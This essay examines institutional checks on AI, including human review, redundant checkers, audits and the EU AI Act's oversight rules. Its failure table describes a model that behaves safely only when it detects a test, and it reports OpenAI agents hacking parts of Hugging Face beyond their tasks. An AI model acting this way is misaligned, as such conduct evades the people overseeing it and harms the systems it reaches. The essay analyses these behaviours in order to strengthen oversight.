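# Institutional checks on AI: what human oversight, audits and constraints on developers can and cannot catch

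## Why rely on institutions rather than trust the AI or a person?

An institutional check is a standing arrangement that lets a separate party examine, report on or stop what another party does. Financial audits of companies and court reviews of arrests are examples. For artificial intelligence, the separate party might be a person who reviews a system's decisions, a second AI system, a team inside the developer, an outside auditor, a government agency, or a court or insurer that steps in after someone is harmed. People who favour such checks disagree widely about which to build, but they agree that safety should not rest on the good conduct of any one machine, person or company.

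Someone who relies on an AI system without any check is trusting the system's output, the judgement of whoever uses or commands it, and the developer's word that it is safe. Any one of these can fail even when the other two are sound.

### Output, user and developer

Lawyers' court filings have included many examples of bad AI output. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which a federal court in Delaware discovered that a brief relied on legal authorities an AI system had made up. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

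An AI's output can also be an action. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that in July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after facial recognition software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the check. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his complaint accuses the detective of relying on the match alone, although department policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the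 suit go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has yet to rule on what the detective did. If the complaint is right, he showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, and Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes several of them to poor detective work as well as misuse of the software.

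The case of Cruise, then the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, shows the risk of relying on a developer's word. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise's report to federal safety regulators left out the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. The omission came to light partly because a street crash leaves witnesses, an injured person and video. The claims of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, are harder to test from outside because the model and most of the records of its behaviour stay on computers that the company controls.

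### What a check needs, and what it has to catch

The Florence police had a rule against what the detective allegedly did. A rule becomes a check only when someone else has to verify that it was followed. Suppose the department had also required a supervisor to approve every arrest that began with a face match. Whether the supervisor would have caught the mistake depends on four conditions.

To catch the failure, the supervisor needs access to the bank's footage and time records, not just the detective's summary of them. She needs the skill to recognise the failure, including some idea of how often the software picks out a lookalike. She also needs an incentive to report it; if her superiors rate her on arrests made, she has a reason to let it pass. Finally, she needs the authority to have the failure stopped before officers go to the man's door. The federal judge had the authority to act,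 but used it two years after the arrest.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, even a brilliant auditor will miss problems that appear only in material the developer withholds.

The failures that a check on AI might have to catch fall into six types.

| Failure type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated error | A mistake by one party that another, looking separately, would probably not make | A lawyer cites a case that an AI system invented, and a clerk who looks it up finds no such case. |
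| Shared error | A mistake that several checkers make for the same reason | A detective and a prosecutor both start from the same wrong face match, and both settle on the same innocent man. |
| Model deception | An AI system misleads its overseers, or behaves differently when they test it | A model refuses to help with a cyberattack when it detects a safety test, then helps a customer who asks for the same thing. |
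| Developer concealment | A company hides, misstates or declines to look for a risk | Cruise reports a crash and leaves out that its car dragged the victim. |
| Capture | A checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks | An auditor softens a finding because the developer decides whether to hire it again. |
| Abuse of command | People formally in charge of an AI system use it for illegitimate ends | A president who has lost an election orders automated police units to detain the winner. |

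A real event can fit more than one row. Hundreds of agents breaking into Hugging Face together looks more like shared error than isolated error, and if the agents also hid what they were doing from the people running the tests, it was model deception too. The types still need separate treatment, because a second reader who reliably spots an invented citation may be no help when a company withholds its test results.

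### Madison's argument

The theory behind such checks is much older than computing. In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay published in February 1788 under the name Publius, James Madison explained to New Yorkers how the branches of government under the proposed US Constitution would keep one another within bounds. He thought this had to come from the structure of the government, because written limits on each branch's powers would not be enough.

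In his design, each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. No branch should control another's pay, because judges who depend on the legislature for their salaries are independent in name only. Each official must also have the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the other branches. He based this design on his view of human nature. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since they are not, the design has to use each officeholder's private interest to protect the public's rights.

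Madison already covers three of the four conditions. His constitutional means are authority, and his personal motives are incentive. Skill appears in his exception for judges, whose work needs special qualifications, so the best way of choosing them may have to override the rule about separate appointment. He doesn't address the fourth condition, access, and seems to assume that one branch can see what another is doing. With AI, access is often the hardest condition to meet.

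One reason the argument might carry over to AI is that it doesn't depend on knowing an official's real motives. It only requires designing institutions for the case where those motives are bad. Nobody can yet reliably verify what an advanced AI system will do in every situation, or what its developer will do under commercial pressure, so a method that works without that knowledge is attractive.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, gives the second reason. Dean Ball heads the strategic futures team at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Ball argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which limited what they could do. Autonomous machines may soon let a state use force without willing soldiers, and data centres may let it raise revenue without much human labour. This informal check on the abuse of power would then disappear,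 and a formal one would have to replace it. Ball proposes Madison's remedy, a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the others. He also acknowledges that some dangers do not begin with malicious people, and cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents went beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because Madison's system depends on ambition. A senator loses influence when a president takes over the Senate's powers, and will fight to keep it. An AI system assigned to review another has no such stake unless someone designs one in, and two copies of the same model are hardly rivals. Any scheme for AI systems to check each other, such as the engineer Eric Drexler's, has to produce the effect of rivalry in some other way.

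A more general objection is that institutions consist of the same fallible people they are supposed to restrain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers, doubts that humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. The policy scholar Ben Green argues that people often cannot do the overseeing that the rules assign to them. Madison worried that an executive with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and abuse it on extraordinary ones. His answer was that people can check others without being better than them, as long as their interests are opposed. Checkers also need different blind spots from those they check. The evidence on whether AI's actual checkers meet that standard differs by type of checker.

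### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people think the aim of keeping humans in charge is mistaken, at least in the long run. Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. Her Axios report of 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to the argument she relays, refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical, once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Its proponents make a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if statistics show that the machine is safer.

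Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered in a post the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes it at length. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even where central authority might decide more efficiently. He opposes letting AI govern a society, but often favours letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses, including AI that builds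 its own successors without adequate human supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. His 2024 suggestion of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources fits less well, although he offered it as one possibility.

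The car comparison is also a weaker argument against checks than it seems. The case for letting cars drive themselves rests on crash statistics, which someone other than the carmaker has to be able to verify. Unlike driving, governing has no agreed measure of failure and not many trials, which is a better reason for Amodei's line than the one about efficiency.

Rival executives took the other side, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and on 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei had already complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Control by "people"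 could also mean control by very few people, such as a handful of executives who command every powerful system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice.

### The case for building institutions

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, above all international ones, able to put them into practice. He called this "perhaps" the most urgent challenge. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call in English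 for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He also wants decisions about life, liberty and the use of force to remain under effective and informed human control, which a distracted official with an approval button would not provide. He does not say in the address who would staff these institutions or what powers they would have over a company or state that refused to cooperate.

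Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in an essay that treats AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge. He disputes the idea that safety is mainly a matter of technical alignment, which he defines as getting AI systems' actions to serve their operators' goals and intentions. He argues that alignment would be enough only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where reactors and bombs almost always do what their users want, and the continuing danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. He also expects many people to have powerful AI, some of them reckless, so there will be no single moment after which the problem is solved. He would focus on government capacity, transparency and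 accountability, and preparation for disasters.

In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, objects that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is sufficient, but that it is still necessary. Without it, he argues, more and more people will be able to run systems that are indifferent to human survival. He draws a comparison with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, where somebody has to invent good containment and somebody else has to press the laboratories to use it. Casper answers that alignment is more likely than not already good enough, and that further progress can shorten the time available and make misuse more harmful.

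Byrnes makes the stronger argument. Casper observes that catastrophes rarely come from people who follow best practice, but this assumes that somebody has worked out what best practice is. The institutions Casper wants also depend on technical work, since an inspector who cannot tell whether a model is deceiving her lacks the access and skill she needs. But Casper's point about commanders still holds, because an AI system that faithfully obeys its operator does nothing to stop an operator who means harm, and makes that operator more capable.

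Another commenter disputes the word "never-ending", arguing that systems much smarter than people would solve most coordination problems and that present-day institutions matter only for a critical period of a few decades at most. Casper thinks ordinary institutions are unlikely to lose control in that way, and warns that believing they will can excuse harmful conduct. Under both forecasts, people must still decide for some years which systems to build and how far to rely on them, with no settled way of knowing whether an AI system or its developer deserves trust.

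## When does adding a checker reduce errors?

If one checker is not reliable enough, an institution can add a second. The pair may be much safer than either checker alone, or it may cost twice as much and be no safer. The result depends largely on how the institution combines their verdicts and how often they make the same mistake.

### Two ways to combine two checkers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes wrongly accept or reject them. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it, much as an entrepreneur turned down by one bank can try another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

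Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a bank's software, and 20 of them would open a security hole. Each checker misses 20% of these bad outputs and wrongly blocks 10% of the 980 good ones. On average, a single checker lets 4 bad outputs pass and blocks 98 good ones.

Now the bank hires a second checker and requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a bad output is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so an average of 0.8 bad outputs pass. But only 81% of good outputs (0.9 × 0.9) get past both checkers, so the pair wrongly blocks about 186 of them.

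If approval from either checker is enough, the pair blocks a bad output only when both checkers catch it. This happens 64% of the time, so 7.2 bad outputs pass. The pair blocks a good output only when both checkers wrongly reject it, which happens 1% of the time, or to about 10 outputs.

Requiring approval from both checkers stops 3.2 more bad outputs than using a single checker, but it also blocks 88 more good ones, or about 28 good outputs for every bad one. So the second checker is worth having only if a bad output does more than about 28 times as much harm as a wrongful block, even before counting the checker's salary. A security flaw in a bank's software probably does that much harm, unlike a clumsy reply to a customer. Letting either checker approve makes more sense where wrongful blocks are the main worry, as when a second reviewer can restore an account that the first suspended.

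Committees fall between these two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation costs something. In the bank's case, requiring two of three independent checkers to approve would let through 2.1 bad outputs and block 27 good ones. Both numbers are lower than with a single checker, but labour costs three times as much.

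### When checkers share mistakes

All these figures assume that when one checker misses a bad output, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. In practice some flaws are hard for everyone to see, and two people with the same training who read the same summary will tend to overlook the same things.

The correlation between their errors, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the checkers always miss the same outputs. If each checker misses a share p of the bad outputs, the chance that both miss one is

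p² + r·p(1−p)

The p² term is the chance that both checkers miss a bad output if their errors are independent, and the rest of the formula is the extra risk from shared errors. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the chance that both miss rises from 4% to 12%, so 2.4 bad outputs pass instead of 0.8. The second checker catches only 40% of what the first one missed, down from 80%. At r = 1 the formula reduces to p, so the pair passes 4 bad outputs, as many as one checker alone.

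| Arrangement | Bad outputs that pass, of 20 | Good outputs blocked, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 4 | 98 |
| Either of two may approve, r = 0 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Two of three must approve, r = 0 | 2.1 | 27 |
| Both of two must approve, r = 0 | 0.8 | 186 |
| Both of two must approve, r = 0.5 | 2.4 | 142 |
| Both of two must approve, r = 1 | 4 | 98 |

The last two rows assume that wrongful blocks are as strongly correlated as misses. In that case, a correlation of 0.5 halves both the benefit of the second checker and the number of additional good outputs it blocks, while the bank still pays a full salary.

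Adding more checkers may not help much. Suppose r is 0.5 because half of the outputs have some feature that leads every checker to the same verdict, right or wrong, while the checkers judge the other half independently. A third checker with a veto then cuts the bad outputs that pass from 2.4 to 2.1, and blocks 40 more good ones. Even an unlimited number of checkers would let 2 bad outputs through. The bank would do better to look for a checker with different blind spots. The same choice arises when AI systems check one another, since different models' errors can also be correlated.

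### Majority votes

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on voting, his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority, each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The group is then more likely to be right as it grows, with its chance of being right approaching certainty. If members are right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%.

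The theorem also implies that adding members makes a jury less accurate when each member is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a single person does better than a majority vote of three, which is right 35% of the time, or of 101, which is right about 2% of the time.

A checker who is right about most outputs can still do worse than a coin toss on the bad ones. In the bank's example, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time, but a hundred such people would unanimously approve every security hole. Or suppose one kind of flaw is so subtle that each checker catches it only 40% of the time. A majority of three will catch it 35% of the time, but if each of the three has a veto, they will catch it 78% of the time. A veto is therefore safer than a majority vote for rare and subtle dangers, as long as the institution can handle the false alarms.

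The independence assumption also fails when checkers all rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors observe a shared body of evidence rather than the crime itself. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion it supports. In the Florence arrest, one officer with the bank's time records would have been a more useful check than a hundred officers looking at the same face match.

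Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions, that voters judge independently and that each is right more than half the time, are hard to justify together. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything that could sway all the voters together, including how misleading the case is. But in a misleading case most voters are likely to be wrong, so the second assumption fails. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows from the assumptions and should not be expected of real groups.

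A large group can tolerate some copying, however. For example, members might each be right 80% of the time when they think independently, but sometimes copy a leader. When the leader is wrong, a member votes correctly only by thinking independently and getting the answer right. If members copy less than 37.5% of the time, more than half of a large enough group will vote correctly and overrule the leader. If they copy more often than that, the group will make the same mistake as the leader.

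### Redundancy in organisations

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a flight on which the plane's rudder was impaired. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and later told Landau that such safety factors were built into all planes. Landau thought governments should learn from this. An organisation with no overlap works only if every part of it does, yet administrators tended to treat any overlap between agencies as waste.

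Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had to build a dependable computer out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. STLE's *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems* credits von Neumann with discovering that a redundant system can be more reliable than its parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau stressed how little redundancy this could take, because "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield geometric increases in reliability. At the bank, one, two and three independent checkers with vetoes would let through 4, 0.8 and 0.16 bad outputs.

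Sah (1991) discusses a related theorem by Moore and Shannon, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable components. The system would need infinitely many components, so in economic terms its cost would be infinite.

Landau also argued that a second checker can be useful even if it doesn't stop anything. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors because it has nothing to compare its results with. The same blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average. It became clear that a launch could cost less than $100 million only when SpaceX built a competing rocket.

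A similar method uses two checkers who work separately to estimate how many errors both missed. At the bank, each catches 16 of the 20 bad outputs, and if they are independent, about 12.8 of their catches will be the same. A manager who doesn't know the true total can see that the second checker found 80% of what the first one found, and infer that she finds about 80% of all bad outputs. Her 16 catches then imply a total of about 20, of which both checkers missed about 0.8. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

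With a correlation of 0.5, the checkers both catch 14.4 of the bad outputs. The manager would calculate that only 0.2 got past both, when the real number is 2.4. Shared errors make the checkers agree more often, which looks like evidence that they are good at their jobs.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which apply even if the guards are good at their work.

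An extra component can bring down the whole system. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, also disable every other engine. A plane with one engine is lost whenever that engine fails. Adding a second engine doubles the number of failures, but only 40% of them are fatal, so the risk falls to about 80% of the single-engine risk. A third engine raises it to about 120%. Boeing used a similar analysis when it decided to give the 777 two engines. Adding guards carries the same kind of risk, because each new recruit might be an insider who helps the attackers. Similarly, a reviewer hired to inspect an AI developer's model could steal it.

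Sagan's next reason is shirking. Unlike spare engines, people may take less care if they believe a colleague will catch whatever they miss. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than a hundred people had reviewed it. Norman has no direct evidence of shirking, though, and careful reviewers could also have missed the error if they all relied on the same faulty drawing.

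Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second checker. With the bank's figures, if both checkers must approve and their errors are independent, each one's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to about 45% before the pair did no better than one careful person. If they share blind spots and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a modest rise to 31% would be enough.

The last reason is that people take more risks when they have a backup. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint had two rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported a delay. They changed their minds, according to Sagan, when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, and nobody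 considered that the cold would affect both.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same accident. They write that during the Apollo programme, a unit outside the chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including whether to launch. For the shuttle, NASA saved money by cutting tests, parallel designs and independent reviews. Thiokol's engineers asked to postpone the launch, but their warning never reached the official who made the final decision.

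These accounts are compatible. NASA kept a backup O-ring that was exposed to the same cold as the primary one, and gave up reviewers who might have had a different view. The engineers had the access and skill to see the problem, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch, and a third O-ring would not have given it to them.

### How strong are these effects?

Sagan showed that extra guards could reduce security, but not that they usually do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objects that nobody had public data on how strong the effects are, and that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. If each added guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness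 by 15% of its current level, the force keeps improving up to five guards and never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, the force becomes nearly 100% effective as guards are added.

Bunn adds that having more guards can make each one more reliable. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A plant also needs enough staff to enforce a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with something that a single insider could use to cause a catastrophe. He suggests using the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already have to undergo to find out whether more guards help, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

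In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation in which managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Infiltration made security worse because managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them. Shirking alone only wasted money, but it made infiltration more damaging by creating a need for more recruits. Extra risk-taking alone did not backfire either, though it left the system with little margin. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, security recovered. The simulation runs on assumed numbers, including that shirking can't reduce a guard's effectiveness below 55%, so it shows how the effects might interact, not how large they are in real life.

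Norman also says that when a safety measure gets in the way of work, the most dedicated employees are often the ones who get around it, for example by propping open a locked door. The bank's programmers will have plenty of reasons to look for a way around two checkers who block 186 good outputs in every 1,000.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

All of these calculations use a fixed miss rate for the checkers. That is reasonable for accidents, which aren't aimed at a checker's weak points. Bunn notes that security is harder than safety because an intelligent attacker may think of something the designers did not.

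Such an attacker can search for the 4% of bad outputs that both of the bank's checkers miss. If he can keep submitting different malicious changes, he will need about 25 attempts on average to find one that gets through, or about eight at a correlation of 0.5. Once he knows what works, he can use it again, and the checkers will miss that kind of change 100% of the time, however well they do on everything else. Limiting his attempts or investigating the first few failures may protect the bank better than a third checker.

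An AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test chooses its cases in this way, and so does a developer that decides which records an auditor may see. A miss rate measured on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how often a checker will miss problems with either of them. The models also leave out collusion, in which a checker sees the problem and agrees to let it pass.

One response is to have someone play the attacker, as security agencies do with red teams that look for weaknesses before real intruders find them. Landau and Chisholm found the same habit in American football. Coaches assume every play has a weakness an opponent can discover, so they have their own players run the opponent's tactics against it in practice. Red-teaming gives a more realistic miss rate than a random sample does, but only for attacks the red team can think of.

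## What can a person reviewing AI decisions catch?

Governments that regulate AI often require a person to check its output. For example, a judge sees a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail, or a radiologist reads a scan that software has already assessed. How much protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer notices the software's errors and how often she overrules it when it is right.

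### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act describes the job in some detail. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and policing. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses it, called the deployer, assigns people to do so. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable them to:

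- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses these duties alongside Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and give them the necessary support. Together, the two provisions cover three of the four conditions of a check. Monitoring gives the overseer access, training gives her skill, and the power to override gives her authority. Neither provision gives her the fourth, an incentive. A loan officer whose manager counts the files she closes each hour can meet every requirement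 and still have good reason to agree with the AI.

The EU AI Act refers to automation bias, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. But the Act requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, so a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, even though the deployer controls the overseer's workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, though Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias.

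Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An official who approves one bad recommendation may have deferred to the machine or misjudged the case, and it usually takes many decisions to tell which. A court would also have to know what the right decision was. In one example, a provider treats its hiring software as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This fails the provider's test, but the employer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. For now, they think, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention.

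Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the kind of police work that led to the wrongful arrest in Florence, Kentucky.

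These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

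Experts are also prone to automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was correct most of the time, but not always, and asked them to work out when to believe it.

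In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered on their own and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model got exactly three of the four right when they asked it directly. After a median of about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the answers the model gave the researchers.

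According to the published figures, the model had the wrong answer to 192 of the 768 questions. Participants got 72 of those right, but they got about 100 of the other 576 wrong. They showed some judgement, since tossing a coin for every question would have corrected 96 of the model's mistakes and spoiled 288 of its right answers. But in 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them.

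A reviewer with these results is worth having if accepting a bad answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is the same calculation as for the bank's second checker, and it ignores the reviewer's pay. The condition would hold for many dangerous actions, but perhaps not for most benefit claims, where a wrongful refusal can do as much harm as a wrongful payment.

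In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to research when checking its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so both groups were about as accurate as the model even after their research.

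The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If an answer contains five claims and the fourth is false, someone who checks only the first three may feel reassured.

Ten more people answered the same questions using web searches alone. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer pulls good and bad reviewers alike towards its accuracy. Such reviewers would tend to share the model's mistakes.

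Older research on simpler systems produced similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together reduced accuracy in decision tasks but improved performance in creative ones. The combination also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This gives some reason to doubt that human review will keep pace with more capable systems.

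### Green's case against human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments' rules rely on an oversight ability people do not have. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as does Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the machine's advice. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

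The EU's highest court has made it harder for an agency to escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve everything. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it held that a decision can count as automated if the outcome depends decisively on a machine's score, even if an official has full power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

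Officials with real discretion wrongly accept some AI outputs and wrongly reject others, according to the studies Green collects. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, frequently to detain people the system would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

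Policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, but they suggest that overseers should understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Explaining the system may not help them do this. In several experiments, explanations increased people's trust in the system even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Risk scores also lead judges, without noticing, to give more weight to risk than to the other factors the law requires them to consider.

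Green traces the difficulty to what the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge the system's predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green also argues that these policies, besides failing as a safeguard, do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. It recognised that the program was imperfect and relied on judges' discretion to make up for this. It also upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a court has no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, its quality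 matters.

Human oversight also gives the people who chose the system someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software blamed the officers too. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but other people had decided to use the system in a largely Black city, although it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

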